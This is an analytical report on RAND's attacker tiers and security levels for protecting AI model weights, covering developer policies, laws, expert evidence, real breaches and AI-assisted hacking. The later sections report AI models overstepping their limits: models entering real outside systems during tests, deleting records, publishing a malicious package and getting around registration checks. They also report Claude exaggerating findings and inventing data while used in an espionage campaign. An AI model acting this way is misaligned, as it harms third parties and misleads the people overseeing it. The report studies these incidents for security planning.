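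The argument for SL2 assumes that whoever steals the weights also builds the weapon, but these could be different people. The next version of the framework partly addressed this problem. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the April 2026 update, Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors to RAND's SL2. RAND assigns much the same attackers to SL3. The new name lets Google DeepMind cover some of SL3's attackers without claiming to meet SL3, but readers can no longer look up the level in RAND's report.

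Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. These come before the critical levels and trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant. Protection could therefore increase before the full security level applies.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend roughly SL4 for AI that can fully automate AI research, but they differ on AI that only makes progress much faster. Google DeepMind recommended SL3 for this case in its 2025 mapping. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace, so it would already recommend roughly SL4. Google DeepMind also sets levels for AI that helps with cyberattacks and manipulation, while Anthropic's 2026 table has no threshold for either.

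Google DeepMind attaches a condition much like Anthropic's. Its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. It describes these protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's security does little for society if a thief can get a similar model elsewhere.

### The other developers

The remaining five companies are less specific. They published the policies described here in 2025, before the 2026 changes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

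The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have security controls that meet a matching standard. OpenAI lists controls such as threat modelling, layered defences, access management, supply-chain security and audits, but it doesn't give a RAND level or say how capable an attacker they must stop. This omission matters to outsiders who want to know how well OpenAI's current models are protected, because the company has treated models as High in biology since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. OpenAI had not yet specified the controls for Critical models, and it committed to halting further development until it had.

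Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to RAND's wording. Microsoft would protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, which nearly matches RAND's definition of SL3. For critical-risk models, it promises its highest level of protection, which will likely include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on data leaving the networks that hold weights. Microsoft admits that security practice has to mature before it can protect such models effectively, and doesn't say whether effective protection would include protection against states.

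xAI set its goal in a single phrase. Its security should prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This covers a criminal group and excludes a state, but xAI didn't specify how much money or skill the actor has. The most capable non-state groups are exactly the ones that Anthropic left out of ASL-3, so on paper xAI promised more than Anthropic did, with far less explanation of how it would keep the promise.

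Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* focuses on whether to release a model. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta considers, the company limits access to a core research team and protects the model against hacking and theft. If the model would uniquely enable such a scenario, Meta stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts. It then protects the model as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, so the strength of the protection depends on what Meta can afford rather than on what attackers can do.

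Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* calls for security measures that prevent unauthorised access to a model's weights or guardrails once the model reaches a critical threshold. It describes the protections of Amazon's cloud business in some detail, but it refers to malicious actors in general and doesn't specify which tier of attacker the measures must withstand.

| Developer and policy | Thieves named | RAND level | Main thing left open |
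|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, own plan (July 2026) | Continues ASL-3, which covers most non-state groups, basic insiders and untargeted state attacks | None | Protection from states once models automate research |
| **Anthropic**, advice to industry (July 2026) | Opportunistic thieves at first, later teams backed by top-tier states | About SL4 at two thresholds | Top-priority state operations |
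| **Google DeepMind** (September 2025 and April 2026) | Insiders and well-resourced non-state actors, for misuse risks | SL2+ for misuse since 2026; SL3 and SL4 for AI research in the 2025 version | Whether it goes ahead if competitors do not |
| **OpenAI** (April 2025) | No class of thief | None | The attacker, and all controls for Critical models |
| **Microsoft** (February 2025) | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | None, but the wording matches SL3 | The attacker for critical-risk models |
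| **xAI** (August 2025) | A motivated non-state actor | None | The actor's resources |
| **Meta** (February 2025) | No class of thief | None | How much protection is commercially practicable |
| **Amazon** (February 2025) | No class of thief | None | The attacker |

The table compares which attackers developers promise to withstand, and their actual security may be better or worse than promised. An outsider could hold Microsoft or Google DeepMind to fairly definite promises but would have much more trouble holding Amazon or Meta to theirs.

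### Laws that build on company policies

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. This helps explain why all three rely heavily on documents that developers write for themselves.

The **European Union** comes closest to requiring developers to name the attackers they must defend against. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign the code must set a "security goal" specifying which threat actors their protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover outside non-state attackers, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, and must account for what the developer's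 models can do now and are likely to do later.

The code therefore names a minimum set of attackers but no level. A March 2025 draft asked for at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, with higher levels where necessary. Without a level, signatories can meet the requirement in quite different ways. "Insiders" might mean every employee, including the engineers who handle the weights, or only the basic insiders covered by Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. The code does list specific measures, such as background checks on people who could get access to unencrypted weights, and signatories that choose other measures must achieve the same objectives.

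Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the security goal, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI and Amazon must therefore specify attackers for European regulators, even though they named none in their own 2025 policies. The public may not learn which attackers they specify, because the code requires companies to publish at most a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

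**California** mainly requires disclosure. The main duties of SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That phrase covers every possible thief, so it doesn't specify how strong the defence must be. Anthropic deals with such legal requirements in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

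SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer whose framework says it protects weights to SL3 could therefore face a penalty for failing to do so. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise of "appropriate" security, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the description of the attacker vague.

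The two systems also differ on when a theft must be reported. Under the European code, a signatory must report a serious breach that includes the theft of weights within five days of learning of it. In California, theft is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury.

The RAISE Act that **New York's** legislature passed in June 2025 asked developers to describe reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors". The phrase hinted at an attacker tier, but the bill didn't define it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that largely follow California's SB 53. The amended law requires disclosure but sets no RAND level. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

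### The White House accord

The US government has taken a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed a set of commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

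The announced deadlines don't specify an attacker or a security level. The January standards could specify one, which would let auditors test each company's protection of its weights against the same attacker. If the standards leave the choice to the companies, an auditor could confirm that Meta does what is commercially practicable and that xAI guards against a motivated non-state actor, but could not easily say which of the two is better protected.

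## How good is the evidence behind the tiers?

The tiers are based mainly on security experts' beliefs about attackers. Those beliefs are fairly reliable for amateurs and criminals but much less reliable for states, which the experts disagreed about most and outsiders can verify the least about.

### What stands behind a score

Some of RAND's 32 experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the researchers could not simply average the ratings. They estimated where the group's opinion was centred and rounded the result. Most experts also commented on only a minority of the 38 attack methods. RAND reasonably encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, but if an expert skipped a score, a reader can't tell whether they agreed with it or had no opinion.

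The experts gave their own estimates first and saw RAND's tentative scores only in later rounds. Those rounds may have brought their opinions closer together, but RAND published only the final scores, so readers can't see how far apart the first estimates were.

The researchers overruled expert opinion with evidence in one situation, when an expert said that a tier could not carry out an attack but there were several known cases of attackers in that tier doing so. This check mostly corrects experts who underrate attackers. Overrating is harder to correct because a lack of documented attacks doesn't prove that an attack is impossible.

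### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords. They also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Their answers varied widely on human intelligence, physical access, supply chains and unusual routes into a network. They were especially divided over having a large stock of zero-days ready to use and over side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals a machine gives off, such as electromagnetic emissions. On attacks specific to AI, most experts agreed only that nobody knows how feasible they are.

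Several of the disputed methods, including wiretaps, stocks of zero-days and planted employees, are what separate OC4 from OC3. If the experts misjudged these methods, the line between the two tiers is in the wrong place, and developers use that line to choose between SL3 and SL4.

The experts' views on defences diverged in the same way. They largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2. On SL3, some wanted slightly more or less protection, and some would have added or removed a few measures. On SL4 and SL5, RAND reports opinions ranging from the view that SL3 is enough against every attacker to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The first view would make SL4 and SL5 a waste of money, and the second would make SL5 impossible to achieve. RAND's own position, that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to work, lies between the two, and the experts at either extreme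 would reject it.

Experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts access to roughly the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also argued heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some considered this extremely useful and nearly free, while others considered it ineffective and very disruptive. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections rely partly on such a limit, so experts were divided on the value of one of the company's most distinctive controls.

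There was more agreement about which measures belong in a level than about which ones provide most of the protection. A developer that has implemented nine-tenths of the SL4 measures therefore can't tell from RAND's list whether it has nearly all of the protection or lacks the most important measures.

### The 2026 panel

When RAND extended the tiers to research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recruited a new panel of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in their own time. Participants received definitions and rating sheets two weeks before the workshop. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and later asked for comments on a draft.

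The panel was strong on security, with four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence and three in hardware. It had only one member listed under AI research and one under AI safety. The panel was probably adequate for judging what hackers and spies can do, but it had little expertise for judging how AI know-how spreads inside a laboratory.

For each of 44 attack methods, the experts answered yes or no to whether attackers in each tier could use it and whether defenders could mitigate it. The researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They then calculated "gap scores" by comparing the perceived strength of the attackers and the defences, and used these to find security levels that seemed too weak or too strong. Because both strengths are based on opinion, gap scores can be used to check whether a proposed level fits the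 panel's views, but not whether it would stop a real attack.

The conversion also changes what a score means. Suppose all 20 experts think an attack has an even chance of success and therefore call it feasible. If the conversion follows the share of experts who said yes, which seems natural, the attack gets a 5, whereas it would get a 3 on the 2024 scale. A 3 in the new study could mean that half the panel considered the attack easy and the other half impossible. Comparing scores between the two studies could therefore mislead readers, even though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their method as an adaptation of the earlier one. They are also inconsistent about how the experts answered, since another chapter describes them as rating attacks on a scale of 1 to 5. That chapter directs readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but the table of contents lists that appendix as a guide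 to dividing information into compartments.

Most usefully, the panel judged that even attackers in OC1, the lowest tier, could exploit exposed credentials, badly configured systems, social engineering and former employees, and could tamper with the outside software that developers build into their own. These methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes, so they don't require much skill. A state has little advantage over an amateur when a password is in a public file, for example, so an attacker's tier is a poor guide to whether such methods will work.

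The panel also rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every tier. In 2024, RAND's experts had given amateurs and lone professionals the lowest score for bribery. Much of the difference probably comes from what the attacker wants, since know-how is far easier to give away than weights.

The 2026 study may help explain why experts disagree about states. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that costly physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were worthwhile. Participants from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. They may know of operations that the others don't, or they may just be used to working in shielded rooms, and an outsider can't tell which.

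The two panels agreed about the basics of security, but this only weakly confirms the tiers. Two researchers worked on both studies, 38 of the 44 methods came from the first study, and the second reused the tier definitions unchanged. Neither panel had to show that attackers fall into five groups.

### Why counting attacks won't settle it

Counting real attacks is the obvious alternative to asking experts. It works reasonably well for criminals, who often reveal themselves by demanding a ransom or selling what they stole, but badly for states. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of known attacks would therefore understate how capable and active states are.

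Costs are hard to observe as well, because a state can use the same tool many times. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND finding that after a developer of hacking tools finds a zero-day, it takes an average of 6.9 years for somebody else to disclose it. If an intelligence service pays $2 million for a zero-day and uses it in 40 operations, an investigator of one break-in could reasonably call it a $2 million attack or a very cheap one. The tiers count only the budget for the specific operation, which victims can rarely see.

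Secrecy also makes RAND's own evidence harder to check. The researchers accepted a small number of advanced methods without public proof because several experts said that states had used them. The experts may well be right, but readers have to take their word for it, and the top tiers depend more on this kind of testimony than the lower ones do.

A single breach cannot refute the tiers, because RAND predicts only that a system at a given security level will probably stop operations of the matching tier. Testing that prediction requires knowing the operation's tier and the target's security level as well as the outcome, and public reports usually cover only the outcome in any detail. Documented breaches can still show whether knowing the attacker's tier would have given someone a good idea of what to expect.

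### Lapsus$: teenagers against large companies

Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, several of them juveniles, who attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. They stole source code and demanded money, but rarely followed up on their demands. The official US investigation, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), describes some of the victims as among the best-defended companies in the world. Microsoft was one of them, and RAND lists the theft from Microsoft as an example of a severe breach.

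The group didn't use new zero-days. In several cases, attackers got the phone company to move an employee's number to a SIM card they controlled, then received the login codes that the employer sent by text message. They also bought working passwords on criminal markets and attacked outside firms their targets had hired.

Lapsus$ probably belongs in OC2, or at the bottom of OC3 because it had several members. Under the tiers, it should have failed against most companies at SL2 and nearly all at SL3, so its success against large technology companies would be very surprising if they were at SL3. It is less surprising because companies that relied on codes sent by text message were weaker than their security budgets suggested. Those codes could satisfy SL1's general requirement for multi-factor authentication, but SL2 calls for measures such as hardware security keys for sensitive interactions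 with the weights.

The Cyber Safety Review Board also found that organisations with mature, layered defences resisted attacks best, especially those that used app- or token-based login or quickly detected suspicious account activity. This supports the idea behind the security levels, although some organisations known to have been attacked declined to take part in the review.

The purchased passwords are a bigger problem for the tiers. An OC2 attacker, by definition, starts with no access to the target, but if working logins are for sale, a teenager with a modest budget can start in roughly the position of an employee. The tiers assume that only insiders and the strongest states have prior access, whereas Lapsus$ could buy it for a particular target when needed.

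### Microsoft: a state that guessed a password

The intrusion into Microsoft's email was nearly the reverse, with a powerful attacker using a simple method. According to Microsoft (2024), the Russian state-sponsored group Midnight Blizzard got into an old test account in late November 2023 through a "password spray", which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. TechTarget's news story *Microsoft* reports that the account had no multi-factor authentication. The group used the account's permissions to read emails belonging to senior leaders and to security and legal staff. At first, it seems to have been looking for what Microsoft knew about the group itself. Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, six or seven weeks after it began.

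Someone who applied the tiers based on who the attacker was would have classed this as an OC4 operation and said that Microsoft needed SL4. But an OC1 attacker might have got in the same way, and multi-factor authentication is an SL1 measure. The tiers allow both readings because each tier includes everything that lower tiers can do, and a state has no reason to use a zero-day when a guessed password will work.

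The tiers would not have helped anyone predict that such a basic method would work against Microsoft. Its success depended on one neglected account at a company that invests heavily in security. RAND similarly warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. Its example is the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

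The Microsoft case also shows why early incident reports make poor data. In January 2024, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the group had reached source code. It later revealed that the group had accessed source code and internal systems, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*. A researcher who relied on the first announcement would have recorded the incident as a theft of emails.

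### Binance: five months and a fake job interview

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Condon's *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean operation that it also linked to the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit a year earlier. North Korea has rejected the accusation.

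Binance published its own account of the attack, which Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, describes step by step:

- **June:** An engineer on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets clicked on a malicious search advert and installed a doctored version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team.
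- **September:** A second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through two rounds of fake interviews. He downloaded a test "assignment" onto his work computer, and the malicious code inside it evaded the security software.
- **October 20:** The hackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to get into the machines of two wallet engineers.
- **October 29:** They logged on to one wallet engineer's computer, used credentials stolen from the other, and ran the script that started the theft.

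The hackers then took 233 million units of one currency in four minutes. They were still moving money nearly four hours after they began, even though Binance was trying to stop them, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

The length of the operation fits OC3, which allows several months. Fake job interviews and malicious adverts are well-known tricks, but the code that got past the security software took more skill. If the FBI is right that a state was behind the whole operation, the attackers may have had OC4 resources. Going by the tiers, an operation like this should beat a company at SL2 and have a harder time at SL3 or SL4. SL4, for example, calls for strict lists of permitted software, which might have stopped the engineer from running the assignment. The outcome is compatible with the tiers, but nobody outside Binance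 knows what level its defences had reached.

The case fits RAND's wording for the levels less well. Binance said it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If all were serious attempts, it stopped 57 out of 58, which would easily count as a system that "can likely thwart" its attackers, even though it lost $6.3 billion in the one that succeeded.

North Korea's cryptocurrency theft also blurs the line between criminals and states. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of money for the country's weapons programmes. Because these attackers are backed by a state but steal for money, a developer that plans for criminals at OC3 and spies at OC4 might not know which tier to put them in. The tier definitions favour grading by the operation,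 but a developer doesn't learn how large an operation is until it is over.

None of these attacks needed the abilities that define OC5, so they don't test the top of the scale. More advanced attacks occasionally become public, and RAND mentions one that used spyware against the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. Such cases confirm that attackers can reach even careful targets, but they provide little evidence of how often attackers fail.

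### Have attackers stolen any weights?

RAND designed the tiers for weight theft, of which there are almost no recorded cases. Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed public case by December 2025, and no developer appears to have confirmed one since. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). The breach was serious but did not necessarily involve the theft of weights.

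The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counts are a poor test of the tiers. Both companies had shared copies with outsiders, Meta with researchers and Mistral with early customers, so nobody had to defeat the security around a closely guarded model. The leaks mainly show that the security of a developer's weights depends on the least careful holder of a copy.

The lack of confirmed thefts could mean that developers' defences are good, that the strongest attackers haven't yet tried very hard, or that they succeeded without anyone finding out. Binance noticed its loss within hours because the money was gone, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. A state that had a stolen model would have good reason to keep quiet. The victim might keep quiet too, since California's reporting rule, for example, doesn't cover a theft that has injured nobody.

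The lack of publicly known weight thefts should not much change anyone's view of how likely secret thefts are. If attackers had stolen weights three times, and each theft had a one in four chance of becoming public by now, there would still be a 42 percent chance that none had become public.

Nobody has been able to compare the predicted success rates with actual attempts to steal guarded weights. Evidence from other targets is relevant but imperfect, because source code and emails are much smaller than a frontier model, and cryptocurrency exchanges have to keep some of their wallets online so that customers can withdraw money.

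### RAND's case for a rough scale

RAND presents the tiers as a deliberate simplification of a continuum. It intends readers to adapt them to the attackers they are worried about, and it expects its lists of security measures to need corrections over time.

This is a good answer to complaints about borderline cases. It doesn't matter much whether Lapsus$ was a strong OC2 or a weak OC3, because a security team can look at what the group did and prepare for that. The answer is weaker when an attacker matches one part of a tier's definition but not another, as when it has little money but buys access that the definition excludes. A team can adapt to this too, but only by ignoring the tier and considering the particular attack.

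A company's security team can also adapt the scale more easily than outsiders can. The team knows which accounts are neglected and how many people can access the weights, while a regulator may know only that the company claims SL3. RAND invites adjustments like Google DeepMind's "Security Level 2+", which may suit the company well but has made its target harder for outsiders to check.

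## Does AI assistance move attackers up the tiers?

RAND grades attackers by how many human experts they have, how many months they spend and how much money they have. AI models now supply some of that expertise and labour very cheaply, so a lone hacker can do work that used to take a team. For attacks carried out entirely over a network, this probably moves many OC2 attackers towards OC3. AI helps much less when an attacker needs to bribe an employee, tap a phone line or get into a building.

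### Which parts of a tier AI can replace

AI has lowered the skill an attacker needs. In research for RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people, some with a background in security, struggled with the harder hacking exercises even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve all of these exercises with an AI agent, a model that runs commands and uses tools by itself.

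An attacker can also get better results by paying for more tokens, without hiring anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated company networks and found that raising the limit on a run from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

AI shortens the time attackers spend working more than the time they spend waiting. A model can search a network overnight. But the Binance hackers spent part of their five months waiting for engineers to make mistakes, and an AI agent would have had to wait too.

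AI assistance should narrow the gap between OC3 and OC4 less than the gap between OC2 and OC3, because it barely changes the advantages that separate OC4 from OC3. A model cannot give a criminal group legal cover, access to a phone network, or infrastructure that a state has built over decades. It can help write a convincing message to an employee, but somebody still has to pay the bribe and persuade the employee to take the risk.

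### What attackers have done with AI

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic reported break-ins in which an attacker used the company's AI but people directed the work closely. That September, it detected a group that left far more of the work to the AI. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

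If people supply only 10 to 20 percent of the effort, one person can direct as much work as five to ten people would do unaided, and ten is the size of an OC3 team. The real saving was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's claims. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that didn't work. Only a handful of the attacks succeeded. The group used mostly free, publicly available tools, but it had built its own software to coordinate them. The case therefore shows that AI saved a capable group labour, and it is weaker evidence about what an amateur could do.

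*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) adds evidence about weaker attackers. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and reports that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. A hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against multiple victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic concluded that the sophistication of an operation is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it.

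Some of the criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, which approaches the size of a frontier model's weights. In another case, an affiliate went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. As with Lapsus$, stolen credentials gave these attackers access that outsiders aren't expected to have under the definitions of OC2 and OC3.

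Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only attackers who use Claude. The cases show what some small groups can now do, but not how many can do it.

Governments are reporting such attacks as well. Canada's foreign minister said hackers had apparently used AI tools to breach a system that issues export permits, including those for nuclear reactors, according to The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The use of AI doesn't show which tier either attacker belongs in, since a state can use it as easily as an amateur can.

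### What the tests measure

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours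 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost of a successful break-in fell by about three-fifths between the two models.

These tests were easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so users of the public versions should get much less help.

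GPT-6 Astra did less well on a different test, which uses real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI, since the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, but the elite result suggests that the best human specialists still have an advantage.

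Tests on simulated networks don't show whether a model could get past real defences, but accidents provide some evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. The incidents involved seven runs. In each run, a single copy of a model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

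In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. These runs would fit OC1 on headcount and time alone, but an amateur would be unlikely to achieve such results in a day or so.

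The incidents also show how working only through a computer can limit a model. Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an account and tried, but failed, to find money to pay for one. It then found a way to register without a phone number. Such obstacles slow a model down, but a defender shouldn't rely on them.

These accidents cannot provide a success rate. Most of the tests Anthropic searched had no internet access, and the victims were not guarding anything as valuable as a frontier model. Anthropic also found that the safeguards on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

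An attacker can avoid such safeguards by running an open-weight model, although these models are less capable. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that they were six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Earlier that year, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months. The two estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap has grown.

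### An OC2 attacker with AI labour

RAND's OC2 attacker is one broadly capable professional with several weeks to work, a $10,000 budget, personal hacking infrastructure and no access to the target. Suppose this person spends the whole budget on AI.

An attacker with an unguarded copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could buy 59 runs for $10,000 at the median price in AISI's test. These would provide about 910 hours of AI work, or 114 eight-hour days. Ten people working for six months on an OC3 operation would put in about 1,250 working days between them. The AI work would match that only if each hour of it were worth about eleven hours of an expert's time. This is easy to believe for searching a network or sorting stolen files, but much harder for deciding which engineer to approach.

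Most attackers can't get an unguarded copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, so they have to use open-weight models. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The budget would pay for 217 GLM-5.2 runs or about 8,400 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs. But on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps. Extra runs help a model that fails by chance much more than one that always gets stuck at the same place.

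GLM-5.3 is more useful. Epoch AI found that it could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, so the OC2 budget would cover about ten releases. Breaking into a whole network is harder. Axios reported that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but worse at exploiting them. Since GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy, GLM-5.3 probably wouldn't either.

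| Part of the OC3 definition | What the OC2 attacker has with AI | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | One person directing many AI runs | Mostly, for work over a network |
| Experienced security professionals | A capable professional and a model | Partly with open-weight models, largely with an unguarded frontier model |
| Several months | Several weeks of work around the clock | Partly, because victims take as long as ever to make mistakes |
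| $1 million | $10,000 | No. Labour is cheaper, but large bribes and the costliest exploits are still out of reach |
| Major attack infrastructure | Rented computers and free agent software | Partly |
| Significant access, for insiders | None | No |

The AI-assisted OC2 attacker now meets much of the OC3 definition for hacking, but almost none of it for bribery or insider access. A single new tier number would hide this difference, so it makes more sense to re-score each attack method separately. For discovering and using a zero-day, RAND gave OC2 a 2 and OC3 a 4. With AI, a 3 seems plausible for OC2 today, and a 4 once attackers have models without safeguards that are as good as GPT-6.2 Astra. The OC2 scores for bribery, wiretaps and getting a spy hired should stay at 1.

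A small change in these scores can affect what a developer has to do. RAND gave OC2 a 1 for having a large stock of zero-days. A supply of $1,000 attacks on flaws that users can't yet fix would partly serve the same purpose, even though the software's makers already know about the flaws. If such a supply raised the score to 2, RAND's rule would move the matching defences from SL3 down to SL2.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If the lag of six to seven months holds, open-weight models will match it around May or June 2027. AISI warns that past lags don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

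### Do the lower tiers catch up?

This evidence may mean that attackers in the lower tiers are approaching the capabilities of those in the higher ones, so that each security level protects against fewer real attackers than its definition implies. Attackers with few resources are also far more numerous than well-funded teams. Suppose a developer's defences stop 95 percent of OC3-grade operations. With ten independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is 40 percent. If AI lets more small groups operate at that grade and attempts rise to fifty, the chance is 92 percent with the same defences.

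This reading also weakens Google DeepMind's 2025 argument for SL2, which was that the people a dangerous model would help most were unlikely to be able to steal it. That assumption becomes less safe as those people gain access to cheap AI agents.

The other reading is that everyone gains, including defenders, and that states gain most. RAND points out that tests of attacking ability leave out the help AI gives to defenders. Anthropic, for example, used Claude extensively to investigate the 2025 espionage campaign. A frontier developer is unusually well placed to benefit, because it can use its newest model to look for weaknesses in its own systems months before attackers have anything comparable.

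States have far more to spend on AI than lower-tier attackers. An OC4 budget of $10 million would pay for about 59,500 runs at the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins, a thousand times as many as an OC2 budget. States can also combine AI with their existing advantages. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operator that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it automatically when they did. Anthropic linked the operator to Midnight Blizzard, the group that broke into Microsoft by guessing a password. The campaign targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

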